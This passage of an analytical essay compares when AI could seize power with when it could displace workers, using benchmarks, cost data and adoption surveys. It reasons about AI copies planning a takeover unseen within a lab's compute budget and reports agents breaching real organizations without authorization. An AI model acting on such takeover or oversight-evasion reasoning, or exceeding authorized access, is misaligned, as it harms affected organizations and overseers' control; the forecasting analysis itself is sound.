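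AISI also runs longer exercises called cyber ranges, in which a model that already has a foothold in a small company network tries to carry out a whole attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos was also the first model to complete the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show AI can carry out many steps in sequence without help. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI says its tests don't show how well models would do against defended systems in the real world.

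OpenAI has made a stronger claim, that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, this means the model can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them largely by itself. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building such attacks. OpenAI says that during testing Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's browser. The company has restricted the most dangerous abilities to a small group of approved users.

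Finding a new flaw in V8 is better evidence of skill than any score on a prepared test, because Google's engineers had strong reasons to find it first. But attacking software is only part of attacking an organization, whose staff can notice the intruder and shut it out.

AI agents have also accessed real systems without authorization. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's investigation. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests.

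The most recent news is hard to interpret. In early December, US government offices including the National Security Agency issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The government and eight technology companies also urged a rapid move to encryption that could withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody planned for, but he was still waiting for the situation to become clearer.

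### AI research

Research is harder to score than hacking, so much of the evidence comes from the laboratories' own records. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The direction matters a lot. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own:

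| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate roughly doubled in seven months, and more than doubled on the longer tasks. But a system that fails at most half-day tasks when left alone is a long way from replacing a researcher. OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The measured gain would be too low if they started handing over harder work, and too high if they learned which tasks suited the agents.

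The agents' success rates also vary between research tasks. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), also reports OpenAI's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. The 29% figure is relevant to Greenblatt's argument that AI can supply its own training exercises. At OpenAI, AI can evidently help with that work but usually can't do it alone.

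Most of the important ideas still come from people. OpenAI's specialists told the company that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came mainly from humans, although one said an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher believed he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

Two outside tests also found AI weak at this kind of judgment. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished AI papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).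 The models are getting better at it, though. According to Faisal, METR rated all of them "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

### Is AI already speeding up Anthropic?

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", with people supervising, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are weaker evidence than a count by outsiders would be. Leading a quarter of the work also may not make the company a quarter faster, because other work may be the bottleneck.

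Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace by September. The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose main conclusions Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR believes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

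METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, which so far helps mainly by assisting researchers. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, for example, then without AI Anthropic would still be progressing 1.4 times as fast as before. METR also found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

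Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. Some of the remaining evidence comes from staff surveys, and in May METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, among other faults. The acceleration could also have other causes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

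Even if METR is right, a doubling is much less than the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers reported for themselves.

### Ordinary paid work

AI has also improved quickly at office work, although it fails more often there than on the best-known tests of coding and hacking. The scores below come from OpenAI's model announcements, including *GPT-6 Astra*, and from press reports of them.

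| Test | What the AI has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | GPT-6 Astra: 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete professional assignments with several steps | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate a whole workflow | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% |
| AA-AnalystAgent | Answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports | GPT-6.2 Astra: 62.5% of questions right on all five attempts |

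IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, with partial credit counted. It also gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. The GDPval v2 figure measures only the improvement, not how close the model is to a human professional.

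The spreadsheet test shows how much consistency matters to an employer. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right would get the same question right on all five attempts only 62% of the time. In practice, errors probably cluster on the harder questions, but a manager who doesn't know which questions those are still has to check every answer.

These percentages can't be converted into time horizons, so we can't subtract one from another to find AI's lead in coding. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to put several kinds of work, including software, self-driving and computer use, on one scale, though with weaker data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so AI might manage day-long tasks in one occupation and only tasks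 of a few minutes in another.

The four tests in the table also leave out every job done away from a screen, such as nursing, building or cooking. High scores on all four would be little evidence of whether AI could do those jobs.

### Persuasion and strategy

There is good evidence that AI can persuade individuals. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are a better measure of persuasion than self-reported changes of mind. But a donation is a small request compared with asking an officer to risk his life by joining a coup.

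Strategy is much harder to test. ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of it, the ability to adapt to unfamiliar situations. It puts an AI in a game-like environment without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the aim. People solve essentially all of these environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. But ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, points out that the environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike politics and war.

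A takeover would depend most on an AI's ability to pursue a plan for months against capable people trying to stop it, and to hold together a coalition whose members have reasons to defect. Evidence is scarcest for these abilities because no established test measures either one. Researchers could simulate such a contest, but the result would depend on how realistically the simulated opponents behaved.

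### How much of the lead comes from easy tests?

Tasks that a computer can check, such as coding, are easier both to test and to train on. If researchers only test coding more than other work, AI might be just as good at other work without anyone noticing, but if companies train AI more on coding, then its lead there is real.

Training probably explains much of AI's lead in these fields. Epoch AI found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both subjects, and computers can easily check the answers. The failures on METR's judgment tasks and Epoch AI's office work also suggest that AI really is weaker at work that is hard to check.

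But clean tests exaggerate how good AI is even at technical work. Naam, an author and investor, compared METR's results with internal records from Google and OpenAI. He estimates that the longest real tasks AI completes 80% of the time take a person about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous and impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

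Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that experts in the field might be up to ten times faster. Fully correcting for that would shrink the gap to about fourfold at Google and threefold at OpenAI, but it wouldn't explain why the gap has grown. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June, which suggests that AI skill is improving faster on clean tasks than on real ones.

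The gap also seems to be smaller at lower reliability. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's two success rates for October, assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks is about 2.3 hours. METR's week, at 40 hours, is about 17 times as long. The comparison is rough because it assumes that METR's week is a 50% horizon, and because the two sets of tasks are quite different.

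AI therefore has a large lead on clean technical tasks. It can complete tasks perhaps 15 to 40 times as long as those it can complete in real work inside AI companies, but much of this lead could disappear outside the tests. The lead is likely to hold up best in hacking, because a real attacker, like a model in a test, can usually see whether a break-in has worked. In research, AI can check whether its code runs but often can't check whether the idea was worth pursuing.

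Companies lack a good way to train AI on strategy and on many ordinary jobs. If they found one, AI could become better at managing an office and at planning a takeover at about the same time.

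## Does the cost of running AI delay displacement more than takeover?

While inference costs stay high, they should delay displacement more than takeover. Suppose AI became equally good at running an office and planning a takeover. The office would still keep its staff if the AI cost more than they did. A takeover wouldn't have to cost less than human labor, and the AI might carry it out on computers that somebody else was paying for.

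### When does an employer switch?

An employer who gives a task to an AI pays to run it and to check the result. If the result is no good, she pays for both again. On average, a result she can accept costs

(run cost + checking cost) / success rate.

An employer saves money by switching to AI once an acceptable result costs less than paying a person for the same task. Suppose a person does the task for $60, an AI run costs $20, checking each run costs $15, and half the runs succeed. An acceptable result then takes two runs on average and costs $70, so the employer keeps the person. If the price of a run falls to $5, an acceptable result costs $40, which is low enough for the employer to switch to AI.

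| Run cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | 50% | $70 |
| $5 | $15 | 50% | $40 |
| Nothing | $15 | 50% | $30 |
| $20 | $15 | 90% | $39 |

At a 50% success rate, each accepted result takes two attempts on average, and having a person check both would cost $30 even if the AI were free. Raising the success rate to 90% saves about as much as cutting the price of a run by three quarters.

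The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is often wrong. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. Suppose the AI in the example always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest, and nobody can tell in advance which are which. The employer then pays for one AI attempt at every task and for a person to do half of them. At $20 a run, the average is $35 + $30 = $65, so she doesn't use the AI. At $5 a run, the average is $50, so she uses the AI but still needs people for half the work.

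### The bill for a takeover and the bill for a workforce

The total costs of takeover and displacement also differ greatly. Suppose a takeover needs 100,000 copies of an AI running for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and each copy costs $10 an hour. The takeover would have a one-time cost of $1 billion. Replacing 100 million workers for 2,000 hours each at the same rate would cost $2 trillion every year. These figures are only illustrations, since nobody knows how many copies a takeover would need.

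The $2 trillion wouldn't deter employers, though. If the workers cost $30 an hour, replacing them would save $4 trillion a year. Each employer needs an hour of AI work to cost less than an hour of human work, but a takeover doesn't depend on that. The table below excludes the cost of checking the AI's work and of failed attempts.

| Price of an AI hour | Takeover, paid once | 100 million workers, each year | Worth it to replace a $30-an-hour worker? |
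|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 million | $200 billion | Yes |
| $10 | $1 billion | $2 trillion | Yes |
| $100 | $10 billion | $20 trillion | No |
| $1,000 | $100 billion | $200 trillion | No |

At $100 an hour, cost would stop nearly all displacement, while a large company or a government could still pay for the takeover.

Developers already run models at prices that no employer would pay. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about $3,000 per task for OpenAI's high-effort run of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle test described above. A person would have solved the puzzles for far less, but OpenAI wanted to find out what the model could do. An AI able to seize power might also first run inside a laboratory at a loss.

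### How fast are prices falling?

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. Epoch AI once estimated that it fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Those figures tracked the price per token, which can be misleading because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question.

Gundlach and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run whole tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the price still fell about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Prices fell fastest for the highest scores. On a test of difficult science questions,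 the price of a score in the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest range. If this pattern holds, the first AI able to do most jobs will also get cheaper quickly.

*The plunging price of thought*, a more recent Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, found an even faster fall. Across five tests of mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year (summarized in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*).

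*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline. It compared over 21,000 list prices with a single measure of ability, estimated from many tests. Adjusted for ability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though the uncertainty range is about 10% to 59%. The adjusted price didn't fall in the last seven months of that period.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies measured. Emberson and Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Suppose a leading model costs the same as last year's but is better, and a little-known rival now matches last year's model for a tenth of the price. A buyer who switches to the rival saves 90%, even though most list prices have hardly changed. But even the lowest prices in Zhu's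 data fell more slowly than the other studies suggest. The studies also cover different periods.

An employer cares about the price of a finished task, and the evidence on that price is poor. An earlier version of Zhu's paper reported a result for completed tasks, but Zhu withdrew it in November. The three ways of calculating the trend give different answers on whether the price rose or fell. The main problem is that the number of tokens each model uses was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, which is too few to tell whether the 13-fold figure is right.

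I would expect the price of real work to fall more slowly than 13-fold a year.

According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), much of the saving in the cost of running AI comes from distillation, which means training a small, cheap model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI adds that distilled models do unusually well on tests but tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that below some size a model may be too small to work well on its own, however good the model it imitates.

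### What does an hour of AI work cost?

The cheapest models matter less if only the newest, most expensive ones can do the job. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. On the science test, about half of the apparent progress coincided with higher spending.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord tried to compare the costs of AI and human workers directly. He used a METR chart to estimate an agent's cost per hour of work it saves a software engineer, whose time costs about $120 an hour.

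| Model | Cost per hour at its cheapest | Cost per hour on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | About $13, on 45-minute tasks | $120, on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350, on 90-minute tasks |

These are prices per attempt, and a model fails half the time on tasks at the edge of its ability. By the formula above, o3 would cost about $700 for each successful hour, not counting the cost of checking the work. Ord concluded that practical use of agents will fall further behind METR's trend. But he warned that the costs of OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high, and he had only a few models to compare.

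Redwood Research has since reached the opposite conclusion. It estimates that leading models cost roughly 3% of what a person would on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon, and finds that this share hasn't risen as models have improved. Total bills have risen because the models do longer tasks. If one model does an hour's work for $4 and its successor does ten hours' work for $40, the bill is ten times higher but the AI is just as competitive with a person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* contrasts this with using more computation on the same task, which can't continue for long before AI becomes too expensive to be useful.

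Ord's method already allows for longer tasks, so the two estimates do conflict. Redwood Research's estimate is probably more accurate for current software work, because Ord doubts his own price data. But Gundlach and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their tests contain the same questions every year, so longer tasks can't explain why the leading models cost more to run on them.

If 3% is about right, the price of running AI is no longer the main obstacle in software. In the earlier example, 3% of the human cost is $1.80. With $15 of checking per attempt and a 50% success rate, an accepted result costs $33.60, of which $30 is checking. Cheaper chips could save the employer at most the other $3.60. She would gain far more from an AI that made fewer mistakes or whose mistakes were easier to find.

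### Are there enough chips?

A low price per task doesn't help an employer if there are no chips to run the AI on. The 100 million workers in the illustration do 200 billion hours of work a year. An AI can run all 8,760 hours a year, so about 23 million copies could do that work if each matched a person hour for hour. At a 50% success rate, the work would take about 46 million copies.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of a leading model at once, or billions of copies of efficient models that anyone can download. In principle, that hardware could soon run enough copies to replace the office workers of a large, rich country. Replacing the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers would take about 800 million copies, far more than the estimate for leading models. Many of those workers do manual jobs, which would also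 require robots.

Employers couldn't use every AI chip to replace workers, because some are needed to train new models and answer ordinary users' questions. Manufacturers also can't quickly make many more. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers used over 90% of the world's supply of two essential inputs in 2025: high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor.

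Supply is nevertheless growing fast. According to the title of a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the number of copies could grow about 14-fold a year. *Compute as People*, a blog post by Milkweed, uses a similar calculation to estimate that there would be enough computation for 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But these calculations hold ability fixed. If doing most jobs requires a new model that takes ten times as much computation, that would cancel most of a year's growth in the number of copies.

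A shortage would also raise prices. If an AI that costs $2 an hour to run can do work that pays $30 an hour, employers will bid against one another for the few chips available, and the price could rise far above $2. Epoch AI expects a shortage to make the leading models more expensive while everyday users move to smaller ones. Companies that own chips or have long contracts for them would be less affected, and an AI able to seize power would probably first appear at one of those companies.

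A takeover needs a tiny share of this supply. The 100,000 copies in the illustration are 0.3% of Epoch AI's lowest estimate for leading models.

### Could cost hold back a takeover too?

A small share of the world's chips can be a large share of one company's. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 billion every six weeks. A secret $1 billion project would take up over a fifth of that six-week spending, and somebody would surely ask where the money was going. At $1 an hour, the project would take up about 2%, which would be much easier to miss. In AI 2027's forecast, 100,000 copies would need about 0.6% of a leading company's computing power.

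Stealing the computation from outside wouldn't be easy. Five companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count, and cloud companies meter what their customers use to bill them. An AI that hacked into many small accounts might go unnoticed for a while, but it would have to coordinate copies scattered across data centers.

If an AI already did most of a company's research, its copies might plan a takeover while they did their assigned work. The company would be running them anyway, so the takeover would add little to its computing bill, however expensive the model was, and the AI would have less extra computation to hide. Monitoring what the copies did would therefore be a better defense than watching how much computation they used.

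The most capable models may also be the most expensive. Suppose AI that can do most jobs costs $10 an hour, but only a newer model costing $1,000 an hour can seize power. The takeover would then cost $100 billion, or two and a half years of Anthropic's computing budget at its current rate. That is a twentieth of the yearly cost of replacing the 100 million workers, but it is too much for any company to spend by accident. In this case, cost would delay takeover while employers kept replacing people with the cheaper model.

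### How long would the delay last?

Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can build a perfect web interface for a complex economic model, but at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. The table shows how long employers would have to wait at different rates of cost decline if an AI's initial price was 10 or 100 times what they would pay.

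| Rate at which the price falls | Wait if it starts 10 times too high | Wait if it starts 100 times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (Emberson and Roodman) | 11 months | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold a year (top of Gundlach and colleagues' range) | 1 year | 2 years |
| 5-fold a year (bottom of their range) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 40% a year (Zhu, per token) | 4.5 years | 9 years |

At the faster rates, cost delays displacement by one to three years. A takeover could therefore come first if AI became able to seize power at about the same time as it became able to do most jobs. If it became able to seize power five years later, it would have become cheap enough to do most jobs well before then.

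Automated AI research could shorten the delay further. Five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would make a given ability 243 times cheaper. If automated researchers made that much progress in one year, an AI that was 100 times too expensive at the start would be affordable within about ten months, even without better chips. But by the end of that year the developer could also run 243 times as many copies on the chips it already had, so a takeover would become easier over the same period.

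The cost of checking an AI's work wouldn't fall at the same rate as the cost of running it, because it depends on people's wages and on how hard the mistakes are to find. A law firm might pay almost nothing for an AI's draft contract and still pay a lawyer to read every line. It could let the lawyer go only when it trusted the AI enough to skip the check.

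## How long is the gap between AI being able to do work and doing it?

An AI that can do a job well and cheaply won't replace anyone until its developer offers it for sale, the law allows it and an employer reorganizes the work around it. Estimates of how long these steps would take across the economy range from a few years to several decades. The longer they take, the more time there is for AI to become able to seize power while most people still have jobs.

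### Forty years to electrify a factory

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the gap to last decades. Narayanan explains why in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a lecture whose main example is the electrification of factories.

Before electricity, a factory had one steam engine that drove its machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator and leaving everything else alone, which didn't work. Electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, so a factory can arrange its machines in the order of the work, as on an assembly line. Narayanan says it took 40 years to develop this layout. Factories also had to change how they trained, hired and fired people.

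He divides AI's effect on the economy into four stages: models improve, companies turn them into products, early users try the products, and finally organizations restructure themselves. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has barely started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. Coding and debugging were only about a third of that job before AI. The rest includes working out what customers need and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the software. That work limits the gain from AI, just as the property visits did in the insurance example.

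A major new technology may at first reduce output, productivity and employment because adjusting to it is costly, according to an economics textbook by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt that Matthew Barnett quotes in a comment on an essay discussed below. Disappointing productivity figures in the early years are therefore weak evidence that a technology will never matter much.

Other technologies have spread faster than factory electricity. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. People also had to redesign factories around electric motors, but Alexander points out that a very capable AI could do much of the work of its own introduction, such as connecting itself to a company's systems, keeping them secure and training the staff.

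Narayanan accepts that a discontinuity, such as AI that builds its own successors, could make the future unlike the past. But he doubts that any lab achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because most of the obstacles to replacing workers are outside the lab.

### Licenses, liability and withheld models

Some of those obstacles are legal. If the law requires a doctor to sign every X-ray report, a hospital still has to employ a doctor, even if an AI reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does. Rules like this can change, and Alexander notes that even the self-driving car company Waymo faced a regulatory delay of only about five years. But many professions are licensed, and each has its own rules and members to defend them.

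Liability can protect jobs that no law reserves for people. If an AI agent deletes a company's customer records, the company bears the losses and may be sued, so it may keep an employee to approve the agent's actions. How long it keeps that employee depends on how reliable the agent is. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, while reliability, which includes consistency and recovering from mistakes, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

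Developers may also keep their best models to themselves, because they fear misuse or want to use the models for their own research. One of these models could become able to seize power before employers could buy a model able to do most jobs.

### How many firms use AI?

Surveys of AI use give very different answers, mainly because the questions and respondents differ. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Bureau's total for all US businesses, and a chart by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, breaks the figures down by firm size. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports on a survey of individuals. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed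 nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The consultancy McKinsey asked companies about AI agents, and Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026) summarizes the results.

| Who answered | What they reported | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census) | Using AI in any business function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US businesses (Census) | The same | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
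| US firms with at least 250 employees (Census) | The same, averaged over six surveys | To October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US individuals | Using generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Executives in four countries | Their firm actively uses AI | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue (McKinsey) | Scaling up AI agents | 2026 | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier |
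| Smaller companies (McKinsey) | Scaling up AI agents | 2026 | 22%, unchanged |

The Census series is the best of these for tracking change, but it is short. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then broadened the question, so the older, lower figures aren't comparable (Federal Reserve note, 2026). Since then, the share of businesses using AI has risen by about eight percentage points a year. At that rate, half would use it by about the end of 2029.

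An average across firms gives a two-person bakery the same weight as a large bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025. Those firms accounted for 32% of employment, though not all of their workers necessarily used AI.

Using AI is also different from handing jobs over to it. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives regularly use AI, but they average only an hour and a half a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

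### Has AI replaced many workers yet?

There is little sign of widespread displacement so far. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected it to cut employment by only 0.7% over the next three. In McKinsey's survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said they regularly used AI somewhere in the business, but only 37% said it had increased their profits.

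Executives are fairly good at predicting how many firms will use AI soon. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared businesses' plans with what they did six months later. In late 2025, over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, businesses expected AI use to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Predicting the effect on jobs three years ahead is much harder, because it depends on what AI will be able to do by then.

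Small businesses have also cut few jobs. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of businesses that had taken part in the bank's training program, so the sample isn't typical of small businesses. Of those that used AI, 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added staff. Only 18% of the businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

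But counting layoffs could miss much of the displacement. According to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026), small firms were about four times as likely to skip hiring someone because of AI as to lay someone off. This would hurt people looking for their first job more than people who already have one. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. That gap is consistent with firms skipping hires because of AI, but a weak market for new graduates can have other causes.

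AI has so far increased coding activity much more than software output. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (MIT Sloan, September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. We would expect this if writing code was never the main bottleneck.

These figures show how people use AI that can't do most jobs, so they don't measure the deployment gap, which begins only when AI can. Firms may have replaced few workers because they are slow to reorganize, or because the AI isn't yet good enough. Narayanan suggests that people who have tried to use AI without much success may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. If poor reliability is the main obstacle, adoption could speed up sharply once AI becomes reliable, but better AI would help much less if the main obstacle is the way firms work.

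### The case for a window

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the gap could give AI time to take over. He compares the date when world output starts to grow noticeably faster with what he calls the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. He sees no reason to expect the dates to coincide, and thinks the point of no return will probably come first.

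One of his reasons is that speeding up the world economy means designing products, building factories and displacing established companies, which may take years. Winning a political struggle or a war can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI could also influence a political faction while it was still far too expensive to replace ordinary workers. And in a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep the best AI off the market, so that it affected the balance of power long before it affected growth.

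Kokotajlo also points out that European empires had conquered most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy. The conquests also took about two centuries, which makes them a poor precedent for a sudden takeover.

His conclusion is not quite the preemption argument. An AI might reach his point of no return just by persuading officials to ignore the people who want stronger safeguards, and humans could remain in charge for years afterward. Faster growth is also different from displacement, because AI could replace many workers at slightly lower cost without making the economy grow much faster.

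In *How my views on AI have changed over the last 1.5 years*, a PhD student in AI safety expected AI to do a lot of useful work before it could take over the world, including most of what a remote human expert can do in a few days. A commenter replied that AI would be *able* to do those tasks early on, but would also be able to take over before it had *actually* automated most of them. The commenter argued that automation takes time and tedious effort, and that AI companies wouldn't release their models widely enough.

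The student agreed that this distinction matters for the economy as a whole, but expected companies to automate their own research much sooner, and was unsure whether a company would pass up hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars from automating other people's jobs. So far, companies have been eager to sell their models. The four months Anthropic took to release Mythos is short compared with the years its customers may need to reorganize. If there is a gap, it is probably due more to slow customers than to developers withholding their models.

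### Would faster growth give a warning?

Paul Christiano disagrees with Kokotajlo and expects growth to speed up before the point of no return. By Kokotajlo's account, Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could use each generation to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind.

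Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now.

Even a slow takeoff in this sense could surprise people. Suppose humans produce 100 units a year, AI can replace human work perfectly, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth since the year before |
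|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output almost exactly doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in one. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy would just meet the definition of a slow takeoff. Yet growth looks normal in year 1, and four years later AI produces three times as much as all humans combined. Governments that waited for unusual growth would have about three years to act.

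The speed of takeoff depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If AI output quadrupled each year, total output would grow by only about half in the four years before the first year in which it doubled, so takeoff would be fast. If people and AI produce more together than separately, as they do today, AI would raise growth earlier and takeoff would be slower. Much of the disagreement is about how long it will be before AI works better without people.

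The table also leaves human output unchanged, so it describes an economy in which AI adds to human work without displacing anyone. Displacement could come after the boom, or before it if firms used AI mainly to cut costs.

### How long would the window stay open?

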